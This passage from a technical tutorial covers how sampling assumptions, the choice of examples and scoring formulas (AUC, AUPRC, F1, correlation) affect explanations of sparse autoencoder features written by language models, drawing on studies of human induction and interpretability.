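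In word learning, a hierarchy of categories plays the role of the spread. If somebody calls one Dalmatian a "dax", the word could easily mean "dog". If they call three Dalmatians daxes, it more likely means "Dalmatian", because three examples of dogs would probably have included another breed. Xu and Tenenbaum ran three experiments in which adults and children learned names at different levels of such hierarchies, and the Bayesian model matched their choices better than rival theories did. According to a later summary in *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization* (Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2010), preschoolers who saw three examples restricted the word to the smallest category that contained them, but only when they had clear signs that the examples came from the concept.

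Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) disputed how general this effect was, arguing that people narrow the meaning only when they see the examples side by side, not one after another. Lewis and Frank (2018) replied in *Still Suspicious* with 12 experiments on 600 people, and reproduced both sets of results. They concluded that the order of the trials mattered but the timing of the examples didn't. The narrowing seems to be real, but its size depends partly on features of the experiment that the theory leaves out.

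Similarity judgments provide another kind of evidence. If small categories carry more weight in generalization, sharing a rare property should make two things seem more alike than sharing a common one. In *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) used lists of objects' properties to estimate how much each property contributed to existing ratings of how similar pairs of objects are. Properties that applied to more objects generally contributed less. The average correlation between the number of objects a property applied to and its weight in the ratings, both on a logarithmic scale, was −0.43 across 15 categories and −0.63 across another 17 sets of ratings. It was about −0.42 for five sets of photographs, with properties taken from an image-recognition network.

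The −0.63 figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of those 17 sets retained only a handful of properties with any weight. The fish set had a perfect correlation of −1.00, but it rested on two properties, and two points always lie on a line. Peterson and Griffiths also could not explain why the strength of the effect varied between nearly identical sets. They describe an earlier argument that the pattern could arise without random sampling if people prefer to remember properties whose owners resemble each other. The result therefore supports giving more weight to small categories, but it provides little evidence about whether people reason about how examples were chosen.

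### Whether people notice how the sample was drawn

That question matters more for explanations, because giving weight to sample size helps learners only if they can stop doing so when the sample isn't random. Gweon and colleagues tested this on infants with an average age of 15 months. An experimenter took three blue balls out of a box, squeezed each one so that it squeaked, and then handed the infant a yellow ball. The infant could see the box's contents through a window. When most of the balls were blue, 80% of infants squeezed the yellow one, apparently expecting it to squeak, compared with 33% when most were yellow.

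Three blue balls are a likely result of reaching blindly into a mostly blue box. From a mostly yellow box they suggest that the experimenter was choosing blue balls on purpose, perhaps because only those squeak. The researchers' model expresses the strength of the evidence that all balls squeak, compared with only blue ones, as a ratio:

L = βⁿ / (α + (1 − α) · βⁿ)

Here β is the share of blue balls in the box, n is the number of balls taken out, and α is the prior probability that the experimenter was selecting squeaky balls. When α is 0.5 and n is 3, L is 0.59 for the mostly blue box (β = 0.75) and 0.03 for the mostly yellow one (β = 0.25).

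Further conditions tested simpler explanations. When the experimenter took a single blue ball from the mostly yellow box, 82% of infants squeezed the yellow ball, compared with 38% in a repeat of the three-ball condition. Squeezing the single blue ball six times made no difference, so the infants weren't just responding to how much squeaking they had seen. When the experimenter shook the mostly yellow box upside down and three blue balls fell out, 76% squeezed the yellow ball. These infants had seen the same three blue balls squeak, but had no reason to think anyone had selected them. Each condition had only about 15 to 17 infants. The data rule out the idea that infants always assume weak sampling, but can't show whether they assume strong sampling by default or work out the kind of sampling each time.

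Adults reasoning about words on paper were less consistent. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, asked 41 students to compare arguments such as these:

- House cats have a certain property, so raccoons have it.
- Lions, house cats and tigers have the property, so raccoons have it.

If the animals are random draws from all those with the property, three cats in a row suggest that only cats have it, so a longer argument that cites more cats gives weaker support for generalizing to other animals. One group read a story in which students found the animals by turning to random pages in a book section that listed only animals with the property. People in this group still preferred the longer argument more often than the shorter one, 43% of the time compared with 30%. The longer argument won 73% of the time in a group whose story described weak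 sampling, and 66% of the time when nobody explained where the animals came from. The story about random draws therefore reduced the preference for more examples but did not reverse it.

A later study, *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* (2019), concluded that this kind of reasoning is highly sensitive to sampling assumptions. This suggests that the weak response wasn't typical of every such task, but it doesn't overturn Fernbach's result because the study concerned how people use varied rather than similar examples.

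Navarro and colleagues used their mixture formula to measure how individuals assume examples are sampled. In the first of two experiments, 22 students saw temperatures at which a bacterium could survive, or similar data about soil and animals, and judged how probable it was that other values would also qualify. The researchers then added more examples without extending the range. If people assume weak sampling, their probability judgments for values beyond the range shouldn't change, but if they assume any degree of strong sampling, those judgments should fall. They fell by an average of 2.3 percentage points in this experiment and by 3.0 points in the second, which had 20 participants.

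Individuals varied widely around these averages. Some people responded as if θ were 1, some as if it were 0, and most fell in between, often nearer to 0. In the second experiment, some participants read that a helpful guide had given them tasty fruit, and others read that they had gathered the fruit more or less at random. Which story they read had no measurable effect on θ, possibly because the difference was too subtle.

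Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions*, found a larger effect of sample size. Participants saw rectangles containing a black line and judged whether new rectangles belonged to the same category. When they saw examples of only one category, seeing 12 instead of 4 lowered their acceptance of items just outside the examples' range by 12 to 13 percentage points. This effect disappeared when the screen also showed four examples of a second category. When people had to choose between the categories, the larger one even gained 7 points.

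In another experiment with two categories, participants read different accounts of how the examples were chosen. Those told that all the examples were picked at random from a catalogue widened the category when they saw 12 examples, but those told that a helpful teacher had picked the extra eight from that category showed no change. Writing a prompt for an explainer involves similar choices, such as whether to include inactive texts and what to tell the model about where the examples came from. In people, at least, such choices can cancel or reverse the effect of seeing more examples.

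### Why likelihood alone favours a list

Under the size principle, the smallest hypothesis that contains all the examples has the highest likelihood, and that hypothesis is always the list of the examples themselves. For ten wedding announcements, the list has a likelihood of (1/10)¹⁰, compared with (1/100)¹⁰ for the wedding hypothesis and (1/1,000)¹⁰ for the correct one. The list's likelihood is higher than the correct explanation's by a factor of 100 per example, or 10²⁰ in total, although the list predicts nothing about any other text.

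Gerrymandered explanations benefit in the same way. "January, March, October or a church's name in a wedding announcement" covers 60 texts, including all ten examples. Its likelihood is about 165 times that of "month names in wedding announcements" and more than a trillion times that of "month names used as dates". By the same reasoning, a child who hasn't yet seen a Labrador should prefer the hypothesis "all dogs except Labradors" to "dogs".

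The tutorial's number game avoids this problem because its seven rules don't include arbitrary lists, and only three numbers up to 30 are multiples of 10, so the rule and the list coincide. If the game ran to 100, there would be ten multiples of 10. The examples 10, 20 and 30 would then have a probability of (1/3)³ under the list and (1/10)³ under the rule, making them 37 times as likely under the list. Tenenbaum's participants could draw only rectangles, which have to cover the gaps between the dots. Researchers have proposed that children learning words consider only natural kinds of things, which would exclude a category of dogs plus a horse.

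An explanation in English can include any list or exception, so likelihood alone can't prevent overfitting. In the Bayesian account, the prior does this. Sanjana and Tenenbaum, in *Bayesian Models of Inductive Generalization* (2003), use a flexible set of hypotheses and trade the prior off against the likelihood to keep the learner from generalizing too little or too much. For explanations, the prior must strongly disfavor lists and exceptions, because a list's advantage in likelihood grows with every example.

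People don't seem to rule out lists completely. In the experiment on bacteria, soil and animals, some participants gave lower probabilities to values in the gaps between examples, as if the property might hold in several separate ranges. The tendency was weak (a rank correlation of −0.16 between the probability and the distance to the nearest example), and most people were nearly certain that the property held throughout the range. It seems reasonable not to rule out lists for features either, since some features have several unrelated meanings.

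### Whether language models generalize this way

None of these experiments shows how broadly a language model generalizes when it writes an explanation. Ellis (2023), in *Human-Like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, combined a language model with the Bayesian account. The model proposed hypotheses as English sentences, and a separate calculation weighed them by a prior and a likelihood. With a prior fitted to human judgments, the system could predict people's answers to problems about numbers and sets. This shows that the account works when the hypotheses are sentences, but not whether a language model would weigh them this way without the separate calculation.

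Han, Ransom and colleagues (2024) came closer to that question in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, where they gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 arguments much like the ones about cats and raccoons. GPT-4's ratings mostly resembled people's, with the notable exception that GPT-4 did not reproduce the cases in which an additional example makes people less willing to generalize, a pattern the size principle predicts. Both models are now old, and rating an argument is a different task from describing a set of texts, so a current explainer might behave differently.

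The explanations in earlier sections don't settle the matter either. The "buffer" explanation became broader when the explainer saw weaker activations, including "Buffy", which contradicted the narrower explanation. A learner would drop a contradicted hypothesis whether it assumed strong or weak sampling. The two assumptions lead to different explanations only when the new examples fit both the narrow and the broad hypothesis.

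A direct test would give an explainer one, three or ten wedding announcements and describe them in the prompt either as a random sample of the activating texts or as the strongest activations. Counting how many texts in the corpus each explanation covers would show whether explanations narrow as the number of announcements grows, and whether the description of the sample makes any difference. If the description makes no difference, telling an explainer that its examples are unrepresentative won't broaden its explanations, and the examples themselves will have to change.

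## Choosing the examples the explainer sees

An explainer's prompt usually contains between eight and 50 of the thousands of texts that may activate a feature. Early pipelines filled the prompt with top-activating examples, and some pipelines still do. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), for example, gives GPT-4o the eight strongest contexts for each feature. These texts are easy to collect and often have an obvious pattern, but they come from the extreme of the feature's activation range, so they are a poor guide to how much of that range the pattern covers.

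### What the strongest examples can't reveal

The date feature is active on any month name used as a date, but most strongly in wedding announcements. A narrower, incorrect theory is that it is active only in wedding announcements. A pipeline that ranks the active texts by strength and keeps the top ten would select ten wedding announcements under either theory. These examples therefore have a probability of 1 under both theories, and reading them doesn't change the explainer's odds between the two.

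An explainer that wrongly treats the ten texts as random draws will apply the size principle and favor the narrow theory by 10¹⁰ to 1, a factor of ten for each text. An eleventh announcement would multiply those odds by ten without adding any evidence.

The explainer can fairly conclude from the ranking that weddings raise the feature's activation. If they made no difference, the ten strongest texts would be an arbitrary ten of the 1,000, and the chance that all ten were wedding announcements would be less than one in ten billion. But the explainer can't conclude that the feature is inactive on other subjects, because the ranking leaves out the texts that would show whether it is.

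Sampling at random from a longer list of strong examples may not help, because a list of fixed length becomes more extreme as the corpus grows. *FADE* (2025) draws between 5 and 50 examples from the 1,000 strongest texts, to avoid outliers at the very top. Those 1,000 texts are the top 0.001% of its dataset, so the dataset has about 100 million texts. In a corpus of that size, with the same proportions as before, 10,000 wedding announcements would activate the date feature, and the 1,000 strongest texts would all be wedding announcements.

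### One neuron on several corpora

Researchers noticed the problem before language models wrote explanations. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried to interpret neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google, by reading the sentences that activated each one most strongly. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described people taking things out of a pocket or a briefcase. Someone who read only one of these collections would have seen a clear pattern and drawn the wrong conclusion about the neuron.

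To find out how common this was, the researchers had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences from four corpora. The annotators didn't know whether a set contained top-activating sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets for neurons but only four of the 29 random sets. On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

The annotators also read top sentences for random directions, which are mixtures of neurons with arbitrary weights, and both found a pattern in 27 of 33 sets. A clear pattern among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron represents anything in particular. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that these patterns appear because BERT places similar sentences close together in its internal space, so the sentences farthest out in any direction tend to resemble one another. Each corpus occupies its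 own part of the space and has different sentences at the edge.

Some of a neuron's meaning does carry over between corpora. For 27% of the neuron-word pairs tested in the novels and 23% in the Wikipedia passages, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily as the neuron's activation increased. About 6% of pairs showed a steady trend in the same direction in both corpora, compared with the roughly 3% expected if the corpora were unrelated.

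Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets. A pipeline should take examples from each dataset separately, because a single merged ranking can leave out some datasets entirely. When the researchers compared a neuron's ten highest activations in two datasets, the two ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the remaining cases, one dataset's top ten were all stronger than the other's, so a merged top ten would contain sentences from only one dataset.

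These were neurons in an old model, and SAE features should be less prone to the illusion because each is meant to represent one thing. Scoring explanations on new text also helps expose the illusion. When Paulo and colleagues explained features from an SAE with random weights, the median explanation scored 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, barely above the 0.51 for a random explanation.

### Below the peak

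A defender of top-activating examples could reply that the strongest activations matter most to the model, so an explanation should concentrate on them. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested this on image classifiers. They set each neuron in the network ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images. They then added up the changes, starting from the images that activated the neuron most strongly:

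| Share of images, strongest first | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% |
| 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| 2% | 10% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 77% |

The 100 most strongly activating images each matter, on average, about eight times as much as a typical image, but there are so few of them that an explanation based only on them leaves out more than 98% of what the neuron does. One earlier method used only 15 images.

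The weaker activations can also have a different meaning. Neuron 136 responds most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dogs and similar animals, so methods that use only the top images miss the dogs. Oikarinen and Weng describe each neuron as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts, which they fit to its whole range of activations. Predictions from these descriptions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations in ResNet-50, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method. Part of this gain may come from using several concepts instead of one.

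The percentages probably don't carry over to SAE features. The neurons in ResNet-50 have some effect on most images, while a typical SAE feature is inactive on nearly all texts. The date feature is active on 0.1% of its corpus, so the top 0.2% of texts would include all its activations. The percentages also don't establish how an SAE feature's effect is divided between its strong and weak activations, and the strong ones may account for a larger share than they do in ResNet-50.

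### Sampling the whole range

The obvious remedy is to draw examples at random from all the texts that activate the feature. A more controlled version divides the activations into quantiles, which are bands of increasing strength with equal numbers of activations in each, and takes the same number of examples from every band. Paulo and colleagues compared both methods with top-activating examples on more than 500 features. They scored each explanation on 100 inactive texts and 100 active ones, ten from each tenth of the activation range. The median scores were:

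| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each quantile | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Broader sampling gave slightly better results on fuzzing and detection but worse results on the embedding score. For that score, a small model turns the explanation and the test texts into vectors and ranks the texts by their similarity to the explanation. Explanations written from top examples often name a specific topic, which may be easier to match by similarity.

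Explanations written from top examples had higher precision but lower recall, a trade-off that the averages hide. They were better at rejecting inactive texts but missed more of the active ones, especially where the activation was weak. Paulo and colleagues point out that a test on top examples alone would not have revealed this weakness.

These differences are small compared with the one the date feature would produce. On the same test, "month names in wedding announcements" would give correct predictions for the 100 inactive texts and the ten strongest active ones, so it would score 0.55, compared with 1.00 for the right explanation. A gap of 0.02 to 0.04 between medians suggests that the strongest examples are fairly representative for most features, and that the harm is concentrated in a minority, such as the feature for "buffer" and "Buffy".

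Broader sampling can also fail. For one feature, an explainer that saw only top examples described food, leftovers and eating, and its explanation scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. An explainer that saw a random sample described words near prepositions and articles, and its explanation scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection. If the test had the usual 100 active texts from across the range, a detection score of 0.89 means that the judge matched at least 78 of them to the food explanation. So the food pattern was present in most of the range, and the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, missed it. Newer models might make this mistake less often.

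It isn't surprising that random and quantile sampling performed almost equally. Because quantiles contain equal numbers of activations, taking the same number from each gives the same mix, on average, as drawing at random. For the date feature, the expected mix would be:

| Method | Wedding announcements | Other dated texts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 strongest | 20 | 0 |
| 20 at random | 2 | 18 |
| Five from each quarter | 2 | 18 |
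| Ten strongest plus five from each quarter | 12 | 18 |

Sampling by quantile guarantees some examples from every part of the range, while a small random sample may miss the top. The last row is the method in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. It gives the explainer good coverage of the peak, where the pattern is often clearest, and still includes plenty of texts that contradict the wedding explanation.

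*Circuit Insights* (2025) uses a more elaborate rule because most activations are weak. It divides the activations into 20 bins and gives each activation in a bin of n activations a weight of 1/n^0.9. The whole bin then has a weight of n^0.1, so a bin with 10,000 activations is only about twice as likely to supply an example as a bin with ten. The bins presumably cover equal ranges of strength, since the rule would have no effect if they held equal numbers of activations. If wedding announcements filled the upper half of the date feature's range evenly, and the other texts filled the lower half, the announcements would make up about 45% of the sample.

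Examples can also be chosen for variety. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) sets up a comparison between the 16 strongest of 64 candidate texts and 16 chosen to differ from one another. The procedure for the varied set repeatedly adds the candidate whose words overlap least with those of the texts already chosen. This would help avoid selecting ten wedding announcements that all follow one newspaper's template, but if all 64 candidates were wedding announcements, even the most varied selection would contain only wedding announcements.

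### More corpora, more examples and inactive texts

Sampling from the whole range of activations corrects the bias toward strong activations, but it can't fill gaps in the corpus. If every "Tom" in a corpus follows "Hello", no sample from it can show that the feature activates on "Tom" only after "Hello". A second corpus may contain "Tom" without "Hello".

The corpus also determines which features a pipeline can explain. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features in a dictionary of 131,000 never activated on 10 million tokens of RedPajama, a collection of web text. Only 1% never activated on the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data. Among the features that did activate, the median detection score differed little between the two corpora, at 0.74 on RedPajama and 0.76 on the Pile.

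van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, looked at individual features and found much less agreement. They scored the same features on the Pile, on Wikipedia, on computer code and on C4, another general collection of web text. The average simulation score on one small model stayed between 0.57 and 0.71, but the ranking of features changed almost completely. Even between the Pile and C4, the ten best-scoring features overlapped less than they would by chance. van der Ben and colleagues attribute this to luck in which examples each corpus supplied, because two such similar collections shouldn't give a feature different meanings. Their results support using several corpora, but they also mean that a single disagreement between corpora doesn't prove that an explanation is overfitted.

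More examples help up to a point. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, the median detection score rose from 0.71 with ten examples to 0.72 with 20 and 0.74 with 40, then slipped to 0.73 with 60. A simple calculation gives a similar result. If an explanation misses a tenth of a feature's texts, the chance that a random sample includes none of those texts is 35% with ten examples, 12% with 20, 1.5% with 40 and 0.2% with 60, so going beyond 40 adds little. The number matters much less for top-activating examples. The 100 strongest texts for the date feature are all wedding announcements, so an explainer would have to read 101 to see anything else.

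Some pipelines also show the explainer texts that don't activate the feature. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* gives it ten snippets grouped by activation quantile, plus a group of inactive documents. The explainer can then see which texts activate the feature strongly and which weakly, which it needs to distinguish "strongest in wedding announcements" from "only in wedding announcements". But the pipeline highlights only tokens above 10% of the feature's maximum activation, so a snippet from the lowest group may have no highlighted tokens.

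Inactive texts can correct an explanation that is too broad, but not one that is too narrow. "Month names in wedding announcements" correctly predicts that the feature is inactive on every inactive text in the corpus, so adding more of them can't reveal that it is too narrow. Inactive texts can rule out "words about time", but random ones rarely do, because only 9,000 of the 999,000 inactive texts contain such words. Ten random inactive texts have about a 9% chance of including one. Close negatives, which resemble the activating texts without activating the feature, are far more useful. For example, "The soldiers march at noon" shows that the word "march" is not enough to activate the feature, and an undated wedding announcement shows the same about mentioning a wedding.

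Showing an explainer inactive texts might also keep it from narrowing its explanation as examples accumulate. A second category had this effect on people in Hendrickson and colleagues' experiments. Paulo and colleagues used only active texts in their comparison, so it can't show whether inactive texts have this effect on explainers.

### What the prompt asks for

Instructions to explainers tend to favour short, specific answers. Van der Ben and colleagues tell the model to "be specific and concise" and to "focus on the common pattern". In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, the instruction is to write a single sentence without examples of words. Paulo and colleagues ask for a description of what the examples have in common, and tell the model it needn't mention uninformative ones.

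The effect of such instructions depends on the sample. If all ten examples are wedding announcements, an explainer told to focus on the common pattern will mention weddings, and one told to be specific is even more likely to. In a mixed sample, the common pattern is dates. Letting the explainer leave out uninformative examples is riskier with a mixed sample, because the examples that don't seem to fit may be the ones that show the pattern is broader. The explainer that wrote about buffers would have kept its narrow explanation if it had dismissed "Buffy" as uninformative.

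Most published tests of prompts don't examine the instruction to be specific. Paulo and colleagues found that listing activation strengths after each example raised the median detection score from 0.73 to 0.74, and that asking the model to reason step by step lowered it back to 0.73. Van der Ben and colleagues varied the explainer model and the wording of finished explanations, but not the instruction to be specific. Testing whether that instruction causes overfitting would require running the same examples with and without it, and comparing recall and precision separately.

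### Explaining without examples

If examples mislead the explainer, one option is not to show it any. *SAEVerbalizer* writes explanations from the feature's direction, its fixed mixture of neurons, and nothing else. The method gives a language model a short prompt that ends with "The target concept is:" and changes the model's internal state at one layer while it reads the last four tokens:

h′ = h + α · n · v/‖v‖

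Here h is the original state at a token and v is the feature's direction. Dividing v by its length ‖v‖ removes differences in scale between features, and multiplying by n, the average length of the states at those tokens, restores a suitable size. The constant α sets the strength of the change and is normally 0.2. The model then completes the sentence in at most 15 tokens.

An untrained model's answers agreed with the existing explanations for only 1% to 3% of features. The researchers therefore train the layers after the injection on pairs of directions and explanations from Neuronpedia. The best version, which uses Gemma 3 27B and 48,000 pairs, agreed with the reference explanation for 52.3% of features in a general test set, 56.1% in a set with stricter quality requirements, and 80.5% in a set of 200 features from the beginning of the dictionary. With only 1,500 pairs, agreement still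 reached 36.4%, 41.3% and 74.0%. Agreement was much lower for features from late layers, such as layer 53, where it was about 25% on the two larger sets.

These figures don't measure scope, because the model that judges agreement is told to answer yes if one concept is a subset or superset of the other, or if the two are strongly associated. "Month names in wedding announcements" and "words about time" would both count as agreeing with "month names used as dates".

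The training data are also a concern because Neuronpedia's explanations come from top-activating examples. When the researchers checked 200 features by hand, the top examples had no coherent pattern for 155 of them, and only 23 had both a coherent pattern and an accurate explanation. The researchers therefore filter the data with a language model, which first reads up to 12 of the strongest examples and then no more than eight. To qualify for training, an explanation must fit at least 87.5% of those eight and score at least 4 out of 5 for specificity. The stricter test sets require a specificity score of 5.

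This filter rewards specificity. Its specificity scale penalizes explanations for being too broad, but nothing in the filter penalizes them for being too narrow. The examples can't reveal that an explanation is too narrow, since they all come from the feature's peak. "Month names in wedding announcements" would fit all eight examples and could well get a 5. A model trained on such explanations may learn to describe a feature's peak, even though it never sees an example when it writes.

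The paper's cases are consistent with this, though they are few and were selected. For a feature that Neuronpedia described as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", the trained model wrote "forever", the word that consistently had the highest activation in the top examples. "Forever" may describe the whole feature or only its strongest part. For a feature whose top examples all centre on the word "lively", the model wrote "lively atmosphere", which is too narrow even for those examples because they also included lively debates and lively music.

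One experiment came close to testing a request for specificity. The researchers added "Answer with a specific label" to the prompt, in both training and use, and agreement fell from 52.3% to 52.2%, from 80.5% to 78.0%, and from 56.1% to 54.9%. The largest drop was five features out of 200, from a single training run. Because the judge accepts subsets and supersets, the request could have made every explanation narrower without affecting the result.

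## Choosing the formula for the score

Once a judge has predicted which texts activate a feature, a formula turns the predictions into a score. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses the area under a curve (AUC). *NeuronScope* (2026), which presents a method for explaining neurons with several meanings, uses correlation. SAEBench, a collection of standard tests for SAEs, uses plain accuracy, according to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025). These formulas can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. The explanation "words about time" is wrong for 90% of the texts it covers, yet some of the formulas give it almost the same score as the right explanation of the date feature.

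### Eight scores for the date feature

Every text in a corpus belongs to one of four groups, depending on whether the explanation covers it and whether the feature is active on it. The usual names for the number of texts in each group are TP (covered and active), FP (covered but inactive), FN (active but not covered) and TN (neither). "Words about time" has TP = 1,000, FP = 9,000, FN = 0 and TN = 990,000. Besides precision, recall and F1, researchers use these scores:

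- **Accuracy** is the share of texts that the judge gets right, (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN).
- **Intersection over union (IoU)** is TP / (TP + FP + FN). It ignores texts that are neither covered nor active.
- **AUC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random active text gets a higher prediction than a random inactive one, with ties counting half. If the judge only answers yes or no, AUC = ½ · (1 + TP/(TP + FN) − FP/(FP + TN)). This is also the formula for balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on active texts and the accuracy on inactive ones.
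- **Inverse AUC** swaps the two roles. It is the probability that a random covered text has a higher activation than a random uncovered one.
- **AUPRC**, the area under the precision-recall curve, is Σ (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁) · Pᵢ. The sum runs over cut-offs for the judge's predictions, from strict to lenient, and Pᵢ and Rᵢ are the precision and recall at each cut-off.
- **Correlation** is Σ(aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(cᵢ − c̄)²), where aᵢ is the activation on text i, cᵢ is the prediction, and ā and c̄ are their averages.
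- **Mean activation difference** is the average activation on covered texts minus the average on uncovered ones.

The table applies them to the four explanations of the date feature. For now, the activation is 1 on every active text and 0 elsewhere, and the judge answers yes or no without mistakes.

| Score | Right | Too narrow | Too broad | Gerrymandered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.00 | 0.999 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
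| AUC | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.995 | 0.52 |
| Inverse AUC | 1.00 | 0.9995 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Mean activation difference | 1.00 | 0.999 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| F1 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| IoU | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| AUPRC | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

Accuracy is above 0.99 for every explanation. An explanation that covered no texts would have an accuracy of 0.999, which is higher than the accuracy of "words about time". AUC penalizes the narrow explanation but barely penalizes the broad one, while inverse AUC and the mean activation difference do the opposite. The last four scores penalize both heavily. F1 and IoU always rank explanations in the same order, because F1 = 2 · IoU / (1 + IoU).

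The names of these scores often cause confusion. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* describes SAEBench's accuracy as "average precision", which is normally another name for AUPRC. Some papers also treat the explanation as the truth and the feature as the prediction, so their "precision" is recall as defined here.

### How rarity hides false alarms

The date feature is inactive on 999,000 of the million texts, and most explanations predict this correctly for nearly all of them. Accuracy gives full credit for each correct prediction. AUC uses false alarms as a share of inactive texts, so the 9,000 false alarms of "words about time" become a rate of 0.9%. Precision is calculated over the 10,000 texts the explanation covers, and 90% of those are false alarms, so its precision is 10%.

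Irrelevant texts can inflate accuracy and AUC. If we delete 980,000 texts that neither activate the feature nor contain words about time, the explanation and its errors stay the same, but its accuracy falls from 0.991 to 0.55 and its AUC from 0.995 to 0.76. Its F1, IoU and AUPRC don't change.

Many people conclude from such cases that AUPRC is the better score whenever positive cases are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute this. They show that the two scores differ in how they weight false alarms:

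AUC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − P(inactive) · average of FPR(t) / P(prediction > t)

The averages are taken over cut-offs t set at the predictions for active texts. FPR(t) is the share of inactive texts with predictions above t, and P(prediction > t) is the share of all texts with predictions above t. AUPRC therefore gives more weight to false alarms when few texts are above the cut-off. For "words about time", AUC subtracts 0.0045, which is half of the 0.9% false-alarm rate, because the active texts tie with the false alarms. AUPRC divides the 0.9% by the 1% of texts that the explanation covers, and subtracts 0.90.

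Fixing any one misordered pair of neighbouring texts raises AUC by the same amount, while AUPRC rises more if the pair is near the top of the ranking. McDermott and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on which mistakes matter to the user, and not only on how rare active texts are. An AUC of 0.995 correctly measures how well "words about time" separates a random active text from a random inactive one, but it is a poor guide to what the feature responds to, because nine out of ten texts that fit the description don't activate it.

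They also found that AUPRC can favour some groups of cases over others. In simulations with two groups, one with 5% positive cases and the other with 1%, choosing changes to raise AUPRC mainly improved predictions for the first group. This could matter to anyone who pools several corpora. If a feature is active on 5% of code and 1% of prose, an explanation may get a high AUPRC by predicting activity accurately on the code, even if it does so poorly on the prose.

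### Two tests for scoring formulas

Oikarinen and colleagues compared formulas systematically in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They represent every evaluation as a comparison of two lists, where a holds the activation on each input and c records whether the explanation fits that input. A score is a function s(a, c). This framework covered 19 earlier evaluations, which differed in their formula, dataset, source of labels, and whether a label applied to a whole input or to a single token or pixel. By holding the other choices fixed, the researchers could compare 18 formulas without those differences affecting the results.

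The motivating example is a neuron that is active on pets, tested on images of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall gives perfect scores to both "pet" and "animal". Precision gives perfect scores to "pet", "dog" and "cat". IoU gives 1 only to "pet", with 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat".

The two tests generalize this example. Both start from labels that match the correct explanation. The missing-labels test deletes each positive label with probability one half, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds positive labels to random inputs until their number roughly doubles, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. The score should fall in both cases. The researchers rescaled each score to run from 0 to 1 and counted the neurons for which it fell by more than 0.001. A formula passed if this happened for more than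 90% of neurons in every test.

They ran the tests on real units in eight settings, including image classifiers and the final layers of two GPT-2 models, and on simulated neurons whose activations matched a concept exactly. A further experiment used units of known function, such as the output neuron for an image class. There, the researchers scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate explanation and measured how well each formula ranked the correct pairings above the incorrect ones, from about 0 for random guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking. The table shows the results for the real units:

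| Score | Neurons with a lower score after losing labels | Neurons with a lower score after gaining labels | Ranking of known explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | 0.80 |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | 0.77 |
| Precision | 46% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| Inverse AUC | 53% | 99.99% | 0.76 |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% | 0.70 |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | 0.72 |
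| F1 | 94% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| IoU | 94% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | 0.84 |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | 0.87 |
| Correlation | 99% | 99.9% | 0.88 |

Recall, balanced accuracy and AUC give broad explanations scores that are too high, and precision, inverse AUC and the mean activation difference do the same for narrow ones. Only the last five formulas in the table pass the tests. But correlation fails the extra-labels test, scoring 60%, when half the inputs are top-activating examples and half are random.

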